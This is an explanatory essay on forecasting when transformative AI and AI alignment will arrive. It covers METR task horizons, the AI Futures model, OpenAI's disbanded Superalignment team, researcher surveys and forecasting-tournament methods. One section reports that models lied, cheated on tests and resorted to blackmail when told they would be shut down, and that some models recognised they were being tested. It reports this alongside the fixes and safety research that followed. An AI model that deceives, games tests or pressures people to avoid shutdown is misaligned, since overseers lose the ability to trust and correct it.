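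Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures on its staff's research work. From June to October 2026, the length of real task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest, and he says the gap is widening. These figures cover only four months at one company, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic. An earlier METR study of Anthropic, published with much of its text redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Both findings could be true if AI saves researchers a lot of time on the parts of their work that resemble METR's tasks.

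METR chose an exponential because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It saw no sign of a slowdown. But the trend can't show when it will end. As METR notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, and tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

### Computing power and the brain

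Before METR's chart, forecasters mostly extended the trend in computing power. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, then found the year when a computer that powerful would be affordable. Muehlhauser put very little weight on this method. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and the calculations AI Impacts had collected by 2015 gave dates from about 2019 to 2087. Most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the main difficulty. Forecasters often added some years for software, but he had never seen anyone justify the number.

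Chess shows how much software can matter. In 2003, six years after Deep Blue's victory, a program called Deep Junior played at Kasparov's level with a hundredth of the computation. Even a forecast based on exactly how much computing power Deep Blue needed would have overestimated what Deep Junior needed by a factor of 100.

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) describes this approach as treating training as the main bottleneck. Her "anchors" were comparisons with biology, including the computation a brain does while a person grows up and the vastly larger amount that all animals' brains did during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight, then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper,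 how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040. She weighted the anchors by judgement, and critics such as Yudkowsky doubted that biology had much bearing on the date. But critics who preferred a different anchor could change the weights and see how the date changed, which they couldn't do with Levy's 2014 forecast.

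### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecast on what AI can do instead of on the brain. Its model first extends METR's trend until an AI can do all of a leading company's programming. In the model, this AI, called an automated coder, speeds up AI research, including research into better automated coders. AI then gets better at deciding which experiments are worth running, until it can do all AI research without people. These automated researchers improve AI until it is far better than people at everything. At each stage, the supply of computer chips limits how many experiments anyone can run.

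METR's measurements help with the first stage, but the authors still have to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Going from a 16-hour horizon to one working year (2,000 hours) takes 7 doublings, and going to ten working years takes 10.3. At four months per doubling, choosing ten years instead of one makes the date 13 months later.

They also have to decide whether doublings will get faster or slower. If the first doubling from May 2026 takes four months and the rest take the same time, the AI reaches the ten-year horizon after 41 months, in late 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in about 26 months, in mid-2028. If each takes 10% more, it needs about 67 months, until late 2031. METR's data are far too noisy to detect a change of 10% from one doubling to the next.

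The later stages depend even more on judgement, because they require estimates of how much faster research would go if programming took no time or effort, and how quickly AI would learn to choose good experiments. METR's researchers found no use for any of the tests that AI had designed for them. This suggests that AI's ability to choose experiments lags behind its programming, but doesn't show by how many years.

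### How the authors' dates have moved

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI passing the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described 2027 as the most likely year, not the median, and some of his co-authors expected these advances to take longer. Many readers took the title as the group's prediction.

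By December 2025 the project had a new model. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that its representative dates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. In 一色's account, the old model had relied heavily on AI speeding up its own software research, while the new one gave more weight to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

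The authors moved their dates earlier again in April 2026, and once more in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the authors do. He also complains that many people now changing their dates should have done so months before, because the companies were already describing the same speed-up.

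The project's revisions are large compared with the time left. In December 2025 its model forecast an automated coder in May 2031, a little over five years away. The project had recently forecast one four years sooner, and the main change in between was that it had built a different model. Readers should therefore allow for at least four years of error from the choice of model, on top of the range the model itself produces.

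The scenario's writers graded actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. These grades can be converted into dates. The scenario reaches human-level AI roughly 27 months after publication, which becomes September 2028 at 65% of the pace and April 2028 at 75%. This arithmetic is very crude, because most of the scenario's progress comes late, when AI is doing the research. Progress could run at three-quarters speed for the first year and a half because everything is a little slow, or because the feedback that drives the later part isn't happening.

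Kokotajlo's earlier record is better than most. In 2021, before chatbots were popular, he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten judged it basically reasonable up to early 2025. The errors it lists include two events that came years before he expected (American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy) and a flood of AI propaganda that never came. The reviewer was his colleague by then, so an outsider might be less generous. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in AI Digest's survey about 2025, and that two of his colleagues came 10th and 16th. He and one of those colleagues did worst on the test of AI research problems, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

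That record is a reason to read the model carefully, but it can't confirm the most important inputs, because no company has yet automated all of its programming and nobody has seen what happens after that. Muehlhauser once complained that he could change a forecaster's mind about part of an argument without changing their date. In a published model, changing an input changes the date by an amount anyone can work out. Someone who accepts Naam's figures for how far real work lags behind METR's tasks can put a slower doubling time into the calculation. Someone who thinks an automated coder needs a ten-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon can add 13 months, but has to explain why ten years is right.

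## Estimates of when alignment will be solved

People who forecast AI can extend a trend, though they disagree about which one. Alignment is harder to forecast this way. Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but nobody knows what score would show that a superhuman AI was safe. Few people have estimated when alignment will be solved, and those who have don't always mean the same thing by "solved". The choice of definition can move the date by decades.

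### What would count as a solution

Many people who worried about Friendliness in the 2000s wanted a theory that would guarantee a Friendly superintelligence. In a 2008 comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, Mitchell Porter described the aim as ensuring that the first mind to greatly exceed human intelligence is "an ideal moral agent" by the standards implicit in human nature. He thought people could perhaps state this as an exact problem right away if humans gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the best expected score. Humans presumably don't make decisions this way, so someone would first have to discover how they do. An estimate of when the theory will be finished therefore has to include the time needed to state the problem as well as to solve it.

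Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, has a much nearer target. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the model releases of late 2025, he agrees that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. But he thinks an AI can work that out, so people only need to build one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

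Leike gives no year for this AI researcher but says it is "in sight". Over 2025, Anthropic's model Claude took over almost all of the programming for his team's research and most of the work of reading transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. It could run standard experiments mostly on its own, and it had passed the team's job interview on brainstorming research ideas.

A reader commenting on Leike's article gives a reason why a company might trust such an AI too early. Human scientists work in separate groups that make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and none of them would notice. People couldn't easily check the AI's doubtful judgements separately either, because it makes them throughout its work, such as when choosing which results to plot. If the commenter is right, a company could hand over its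 alignment research well before it should.

A regulator might ask only for a safety case, which is a documented argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write such cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. A case for one model doesn't automatically cover its successor, so by this definition alignment has a separate date for each model, which depends on how much risk the regulator will accept.

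Estimates of when alignment will be solved depend heavily on how much risk is considered acceptable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, said that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation. No company is close to meeting that standard, but a company that sets its own could declare its present model safe enough today.

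Someone could expect an accepted safety case for an ordinary chatbot this year, a trustworthy AI researcher in 2029 and a theory of Friendliness in 2080. If three people shared these expectations but each gave a different one of those years as "the date alignment is solved", they would appear to disagree by more than half a century.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

The best-known deadline for solving alignment is July 2027. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team, and OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

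The plan was much the same as the one Leike describes now. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to let it work on aligning superintelligence. Before relying on it, they would search for problems in its behaviour and internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect those models.

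OpenAI gave a criterion for success, which most people who name dates for AI don't. According to a footnote, the work would count as finished only once other researchers in machine learning and AI safety were persuaded by it, so OpenAI couldn't simply declare success itself. But the footnote doesn't specify which researchers, or how many, would have to be persuaded, and alignment researchers disagree about a great deal.

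OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed, but gave no probability. The four years were a target, like Yudkowsky's target of 2010 for his own project. A research manager can sensibly aim for 2027 while thinking there is only a 10% chance of getting there, so it is a mistake to quote the goal as OpenAI's expected date.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

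One of them said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all of it in the fourth year. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, wrote that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of the models OpenAI was building and less theoretical work on how to make later ones safe.

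Researchers who predict their own progress usually think about how hard the problem is. A forecaster in 2023 should also have asked whether OpenAI's team would survive. To use invented numbers, say the team had a 40% chance of keeping its people and chips for four years, and a 25% chance of success if it did. Its chance of a solution on schedule would then have been only 10%, before counting the chance that the plan would fail to convince outsiders. If July 2027 passes without a solution, that will be weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because OpenAI never carried out the effort it announced.

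### Whether researchers think they are on track

Polls of alignment researchers are usually about progress instead of dates. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 people in the field, mostly recruited through posts on two forums. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and thought the field was neglecting many plausible approaches. On its website, AE Studio says fewer than one in ten alignment researchers believe today's methods will solve the problem in time.

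AE Studio works on neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this result. The participants were also mostly under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. But more than 60% of participants supported pausing or dramatically slowing the development of AI, which fits their answer about being off track.

This question only compares two dates, so we can't infer either date from a "no". A researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and a solution in 2035 would answer no, and so would one who expects AGI in 2060 and a solution in 2100. Most participants did not expect AGI within five years, so not everyone who answered no did so because they thought AGI was imminent.

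The same researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they had expected their colleagues to be. This hope is consistent with expecting alignment to be solved too late, since someone might think the field will be 80% of the way to a solution when AGI arrives.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports an earlier poll, from 2021, that came closer to asking for the probability of being too late. The poll went to people who studied the long-term effects of AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and several other organisations. The median answer was a 20% chance that the future would lose much of its value because humanity did too little technical research on safety. This doesn't imply an 80% chance of solving alignment in time, because some respondents may have thought that AI would turn out to be safe without a solution, or that governments would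 hold it back until researchers had one.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out people's literal requests even when they meant something else. It then asked researchers how hard this alignment problem is compared with other problems in AI. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% called it harder and 21% much harder. Researchers rated it as more difficult than in 2016, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. These ratings can't be converted into years, because how soon a problem is solved also depends on how many people work on it.

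Two other questions in that survey did specify years, and each covered part of alignment. About 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of a typical leading AI in 2028 would be able to know its true reasons for a choice. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading AIs in 2043 could be trusted to explain their own actions accurately. The researchers' combined forecast also gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at every task (HLMI) by 2047. An AI that explains itself honestly could still have plans people would hate, so honesty isn't enough for alignment, but it would make such plans much easier to catch.

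By early 2026, some specialists had become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control, according to Transformer. David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme for a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment.

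The optimism comes partly from companies finding that they could correct bad behaviour. In the spring of 2025, several companies' models had lied, cheated on tests or resorted to blackmail. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI tempt another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone. A third AI then grades the result. According to Leike, fairly simple extra training brought blackmail-like behaviour in Anthropic's tests down to almost nothing by September. Earlier in the year he had been worried enough to write a memo to his colleagues, which he now says "didn't age well".

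A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. Leike's team found that some training data was making one model more likely to recognise tests, and removed that data. The model then recognised tests less often and still misbehaved less than earlier models. Leike concludes that recognising tests does affect how models behave, but that the effect is small compared with the improvement over earlier models.

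The worst problems may not have appeared yet. Dario Amodei thinks they are especially likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it will then have many more ways to deceive people. Jan Leike doesn't claim that good results on today's models, whose output people can still read and understand, settle the matter. Leike, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, all quoted in Transformer, say that nobody has tried current methods on AIs far beyond human ability, and Greenblatt expects much to break at that point.

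Leike's optimism is therefore about when AI will become a trustworthy researcher, and even there he reports a serious unsolved problem. His team spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on difficult tasks with no clear right answer. They made little progress and didn't really know why. Choosing which research idea to pursue is a task of this kind. He suggests compensating for poor judgement by letting the AI try many ideas and then repeating the most interesting experiments. This would work best where bad results are easy to recognise.

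Newer polls have not solved the problem of vague questions. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked forum readers whether they agreed with statements about AI, including one that a branch of safety research was on track. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and recommended making each question clear enough for Metaculus to publish. A question about when alignment will be solved would have to specify whose agreement counts, which OpenAI's footnote left open.

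### How long open problems stay open

If solving alignment means finding a full theory of Friendliness, one possible comparison is how long mathematicians have taken to solve hard problems. Hilbert predicted the order of three proofs exactly backwards, and progress on the 23 unsolved problems he published in 1900 was no easier to predict. MIRI points out that mathematicians solved some quickly and took several decades over others, and that many of them were still unsolved more than a century later.

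AI Impacts estimated that about half of famous conjectures stay open for a century or so. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a half-life of 100 years gives a 13% chance of a solution within 20 years, 29% within 50 and 41% within 75. On this base rate, expecting a theory of Friendliness within two decades is bold.

It is hard to say whether the base rate overestimates or underestimates the time alignment will take. Conjectures become famous partly because they resist proof for a long time, and hardly anyone remembers the ones settled after three years, so the true half-life of hard problems may be shorter. But these conjectures already have exact statements. Nobody has stated what a theory of Friendliness has to prove, and the time needed to do that must be added to the estimate.

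The goal may also change before anyone reaches it. Aaronson argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to find an unexpected reason why it was the wrong goal. He also recommended looking for an easier question that has to be answered first. Leike has done something similar by replacing "How do we align a superintelligence?" with "How do we build an AI researcher we can trust?" If his approach works, people may never produce the theory that forum writers had in mind, in which case any date predicted for it would be wrong.

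AI may be making old base rates obsolete. OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though it still needs to be validated. If AI does make mathematicians ten times as fast, the half-life falls to ten years, and the chance of solving a given conjecture within 20 years rises from 13% to 75%.

An alignment theory would probably benefit less from AI. AI does best at mathematics when the problem is stated exactly and someone can check the answer, and alignment has no exact statement. An AI mathematician could become able to prove the theorems in a theory of Friendliness long before anyone knew which theorems the theory needed. Leike similarly expects AI to make progress in areas of alignment where his team can measure success, such as getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but has more doubts about areas that depend on judgement.

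The record of mathematical conjectures is also a poor guide to when we will have a trustworthy AI researcher, because building one seems more like an engineering project. Unlike mathematicians proving a conjecture, engineers can try something, watch it fail and improve the next version. Anthropic reduced blackmail in its tests this way within months.

### Whether effort grows in time

A base rate taken from mathematical conjectures assumes that people will work on alignment about as hard as mathematicians worked on those conjectures. Participants in a 2013 LessWrong discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, disagreed about this assumption. When asked why he gave MIRI a medium chance of success, Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone else was doing the work, and that it was probably "highly serial", meaning that each step depends on the one before. If the work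 takes 30 years of consecutive steps, a thousand people who join in the last five years can't make up for a late start.

Another participant, Furcas, thought that AI would probably end in disaster anyway. When someone asked how likely MIRI was to have been valuable if the future turned out well, Furcas said more than 10%, and maybe 50%. The 50% applies only if the future turns out well, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a good future is. For example, if Furcas thought a good future had a 10% chance, the overall chance of a good future in which MIRI's work had mattered would be 5%.

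Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, thought disaster was less likely than Furcas did, and that if humanity avoided it, MIRI was less likely to have made the difference. Shulman expected far more people to work on AI safety as AI became visibly closer. He wrote that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig already knew about the risk but thought it was too early to act. He also expected early AIs to help. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, then a few hundred AIs that were no cleverer but ran 1,200 times as fast should need less than a month, since the speed alone would reduce 50 years to about 15 days.

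Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that work on the problem would speed up like this. He thought most of the difficulty was philosophical, and that extra people and money might not help much with philosophy. Early AIs would probably be better at technical work, so they would do more to speed up superintelligence than to make it Friendly. And if AIs finished 50 years of work in a month, people would have almost no time to check it. Shulman suggested giving the AIs small tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer could verify or picking the most useful of ten papers. The AIs could check one another, and people could inspect a random sample.

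The choice between these views can change the estimated date by decades. Suppose alignment needs 30,000 years of one researcher's work, and 300 people work on it. If the number of people stays constant, the work takes 100 years. If it doubles every three years, the work takes about 14. But if the work consists of 100 years of consecutive steps, adding people saves no time, and only faster thinking helps.

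The number 300 dates from 2023, when ChatGPT had already made AI look much closer. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cites it as an estimate of how many people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and compares it with the 30,000 who attended a single machine learning conference. Shulman was right that a leading company would take up the problem as AI advanced. OpenAI did so that summer, but within months it denied its alignment team the promised chips while competing to release new products. Work on alignment can grow quickly and still fall further behind work on making AI more capable.

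His prediction about early AIs has held up better, because they now do much of the routine work on Leike's team. Wei Dai expected them to be more useful for technical work than for questions without clear answers, and that has also held up better. Neither outcome shows whether AIs will solve alignment in time, which depends on how soon superintelligence follows them.

### The race between the two dates

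To estimate the chance that alignment is solved first, a forecaster needs a range of dates for each event and some idea of how the two are connected. Suppose the median wait is 10 years for powerful AI and 20 years for alignment, and each wait has a one in ten chance of being more than four times its median (40 years for AI and 80 for alignment). The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, is convenient here because it rules out negative waits but allows very long ones.

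The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Each bell curve therefore has a standard deviation of 1.386 / 1.28, or about 1.08. Alignment comes first when the logarithm of the wait for alignment is smaller than the logarithm of the wait for transformative AI.

The logarithm of the wait for alignment is on average 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) larger than that of the wait for transformative AI, because its median is twice as long. If the two waits are independent, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of 1.08 × √2, or 1.53. Alignment comes first when this difference is below zero, which is 0.45 standard deviations below the average. A bell curve has about 33% of its area below that point, so alignment comes first about a third of the time, even though its median is ten years later.

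The waits probably aren't independent. A war or an economic collapse would lengthen both, and better research tools would shorten both. If the correlation between the logarithms of the waits is 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference falls to about 0.68. Zero is then 1.01 standard deviations below the average difference, and the chance that alignment is solved first drops to 16%.

| | Independent waits | Correlation of 0.8 |
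|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment comes first | 33% | 16% |
| Median wait for alignment in those cases | 9 years | 12 years |
| Median wait for AI in those cases | 23 years | 17 years |

Correlation lowers the chance that alignment is solved before transformative AI arrives because the median date for alignment here is the later of the two. For alignment to be solved first, AI progress usually has to be slow while alignment research is quick, and that happens less often when the same causes speed up or slow down both. If the medians were equal, the chance would be 50% at any correlation.

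Shulman expected people and early AIs to solve alignment sooner than they otherwise would because powerful AI was near. This would shorten the median wait for alignment as well as correlate the two dates. With a correlation of 0.8, the median would have to fall from 20 years to under 14 to bring alignment's chance back up to 33%. An optimist therefore has to argue both that the dates are linked and that the link saves alignment researchers more than six years.

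Leike's plan relies on AI researchers, which can't finish the work before they exist. Powerful AI in this calculation would therefore have to mean superintelligence, and the time that matters is between the first trustworthy AI researchers and the first superintelligence. A gap of one year is plenty if they need a month, as Shulman's arithmetic suggests, but ten years might be too short if Wei Dai is right about philosophy. Leike warns that AI has begun to automate AI research in general, which could leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

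The calculation also shows how much an estimate can change when it assumes that alignment is solved before AI arrives. Alignment's median wait is 20 years overall, but only about 9 years in the cases where it comes first and the waits are independent, because those cases exclude most futures in which alignment is very hard. AI's median wait is 10 years overall and 23 years in the same cases. One forecaster could therefore truthfully answer "20 years" when asked when alignment will be solved, "9 years" when asked how long it will take if it comes in time, and "23 years" when asked when a good Singularity will come, if it ever does.

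The LessWrong commenter answered that last kind of question in 2010, giving 75 years for a good Singularity and 50 for a bad one. Suppose these are the typical dates of good and bad outcomes, and that the waits for AI and for alignment are lognormal and independent but less spread out than in the example above. The two estimates then fit a forecaster who gives AI and alignment the same median of about 61 years and sees a 50% chance of a good outcome. They fit equally well a forecaster with medians of about 50 years for AI and 100 for alignment, who sees a chance of about 1%. The estimates therefore leave the commenter's median for solving alignment uncertain by about 40 years, and they barely narrow down the chance the commenter gave of solving it in time.

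## What a disciplined forecast would require

Most people who name a date for AI or for alignment have had little practice at forecasting, and nobody has scored their predictions. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a tournament to see how much forecasts could improve. It asked questions about world events with fixed deadlines, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Five university groups recruited forecasters and competed for two years. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts in both years.

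### What training and teamwork can do

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working, so it could test which helped. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 199 questions. Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some discussed the questions in teams. Training and teamwork both made people more accurate, as did just seeing others' forecasts.

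The table shows average Brier scores from the second year. Lower scores are better. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so halving their scores converts them to the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
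| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people working alone had scores about 8% lower (lower is better) than untrained people working alone. Compared with those untrained individuals, untrained teams had scores 18% lower and trained teams 28% lower. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found a similar benefit over four years of tournaments, in which less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11%.

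The superforecasters did best by far. They were the top 2% of the first year's forecasters, and the project had put them together in elite teams. They also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their scores therefore reflect ability, good teammates and hard work, and the experiment can't separate these. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters didn't.

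The project also used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. It weighted some forecasters more than others, discounted old forecasts and moved the average further from 50%. Mellers and colleagues credit such algorithms with part of the project's success, although their experiment didn't test them.

The forecasting questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418 days. Even over those few months, forecasters were much less accurate in the first week than in the last. Someone who guesses that AGI will arrive in 2046 has a far harder task than a forecaster in the first week of a three-month question. No experiment has tested whether a 45-minute course would help people forecast that far ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that tournaments are a poor fit for questions about humanity's survival, partly because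 feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

A good method can also do worse than a bad one on a single question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72, which was worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. The arrival of AGI is also a single question, so even a forecaster with the best habits could do badly on it.

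### Muehlhauser's limits and advice

Under the two 70% limits on confidence in Muehlhauser's 2013 article for MIRI, a reasonable forecaster had to leave more than a 30% chance that AI would come after 2043, and more than a 30% chance that it would come before 2113. These limits are loose enough that someone with a median of either 2030 or 2150 could satisfy both.

His upper limit still looks right, and few forecasts now come near it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave an 80% chance of agreement that AGI exists before 2100, leaving at most 20% for any later date. The lower limit is harder to defend. Interpolating between the panel's dates gives about a 27% chance by 2043, well inside the limit. But the Astral Codex Ten blogger who expects AI to be able to do most knowledge work by 2034 gives slightly over 70%. That forecast would have been overconfident in 2013, when AI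 couldn't write a school essay. After thirteen more years of evidence, 70% by 2043 no longer seems unreasonable for someone who can say which evidence persuaded them.

Muehlhauser also passed on advice from Mike Horowitz and Tetlock, who had written about reports by America's National Intelligence Council. In these reports, the council had tried since 1997 to describe the world 15 to 20 years ahead. Horowitz and Tetlock, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), thought most experts did only slightly better than chance at five years, so they did not expect accurate forecasts at 20. They advised forecasters to give numbers that can be scored, to name events that would show which future is approaching, and to compare their own forecasts with averages of other people's.

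Muehlhauser also passed on other forecasting experts' advice to split a hard question into parts and estimate each one. This can expose a careless answer. Slate Star Codex gives the example of someone who puts the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that evolution had done the hard part of building a mind by the time it produced a rat, and a 10% chance that researchers will match a rat's brain this century. Together, these two possibilities alone give a 1% chance of human-level AI. Someone who says one in a million has dismissed them both, perhaps without having considered either.

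But a forecast calculated from several estimates is only as reliable as those estimates. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own area had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, most said 10% or less. At that rate, human-level AI is about two centuries away. A similar question from AI Impacts in 2023 gave 19 years. The method was nearly the same, so most of the difference came from researchers' impressions of their progress, and perhaps from which researchers answered.

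### Rewriting "AGI in about 20 years"

Suppose someone says in late 2026 that AGI is about 20 years away. We first need to decide what would make the guess right. Tetlock and colleagues describe a useful check called the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. They admit that some of their own questions may have failed the test, because people could disagree about what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power.

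"Will there be AGI in 2046?" is too vague to judge. A better version is "By the end of 2046, a system that any company can buy will match the median paid worker in at least 90 of 100 listed office jobs, at no more than the worker's wage." The guesser also has to publish the list of jobs, name three judges and say what happens if nobody has run fair trials by then. For example, the judges could vote on the best evidence available. This definition leaves out physical work, so the result isn't comparable with a date for machines that can do everything.

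The next step is to turn the guess into percentiles. Asked what "about 20 years" means, the guesser might give a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2046 and 90% by 2080. A straight line between the first two points gives a chance of about 23% by 2036. This ten-year figure is useful because the guesser can compare it with a base rate.

In Davidson's method, a forecaster who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the first year of research, and has since seen 70 years of failure, should give it about a 5.6% chance of arriving in the next ten. To justify raising that to 23%, the forecaster has to identify evidence that is five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

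A forecaster who starts with a 5.6% probability of AGI by 2036 might think that the rapid growth in the length of software tasks AI can finish is eight times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. They might also think that AI's slower progress on work that depends on judgement is half as likely if AGI is coming by then. Together these give a factor of 8 × ½ = 4. The starting odds are 0.056 / 0.944, or 0.059. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 0.237, which is a probability of 19%.

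The guesser may want to add a factor of 3 for companies' heavy spending on AI. That would raise the result to 42%, but most of the increase would be double counting, because the spending is a large part of why task lengths have grown so fast. The guesser leaves the factor out and settles on 20% by 2036. The full forecast becomes 10% by 2031, 20% by 2036, 50% by 2048 and 80% by 2090, with the remaining 20% for later dates or never.

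The median has moved by only two years, but the rewritten forecast is more useful because a critic can now object to a particular number. Someone who thinks growth in task length is only twice as likely if AGI is near can replace the 8 with a 2, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 5.6%, the base rate.

### Signposts and a date for review

Twenty years is too long to wait to find out whether the reasoning was good. The guesser should therefore pick events that could happen by the end of 2028 and that are more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. In the invented examples below, the guesser starts from 20% and writes down in advance how each outcome would change that figure.

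| By the end of 2028 | Chance if AGI comes by 2036 | Chance if it doesn't | New forecast if this happens | New forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finishes month-long software tasks half the time | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| METR's researchers adopt a test of AI that an AI designed | 70% | 35% | 33% | 10% |
| AI matches median workers in 20 of the 100 listed jobs | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |

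The month-long software tasks will probably get the most attention, but on these numbers success would hardly change the forecast, because the guesser expects it either way, while failure would change it far more. If AI matched people in 20 real jobs, the guesser should raise the forecast from 20% to 50%. The three events aren't independent, so if they all happened, it would be wrong to multiply their effects.

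The guesser should also set a date to review the forecast, such as 31 December 2028, and review it sooner if something important happens. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers often neglected to review theirs. When they gave an answer a 100% probability in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating.

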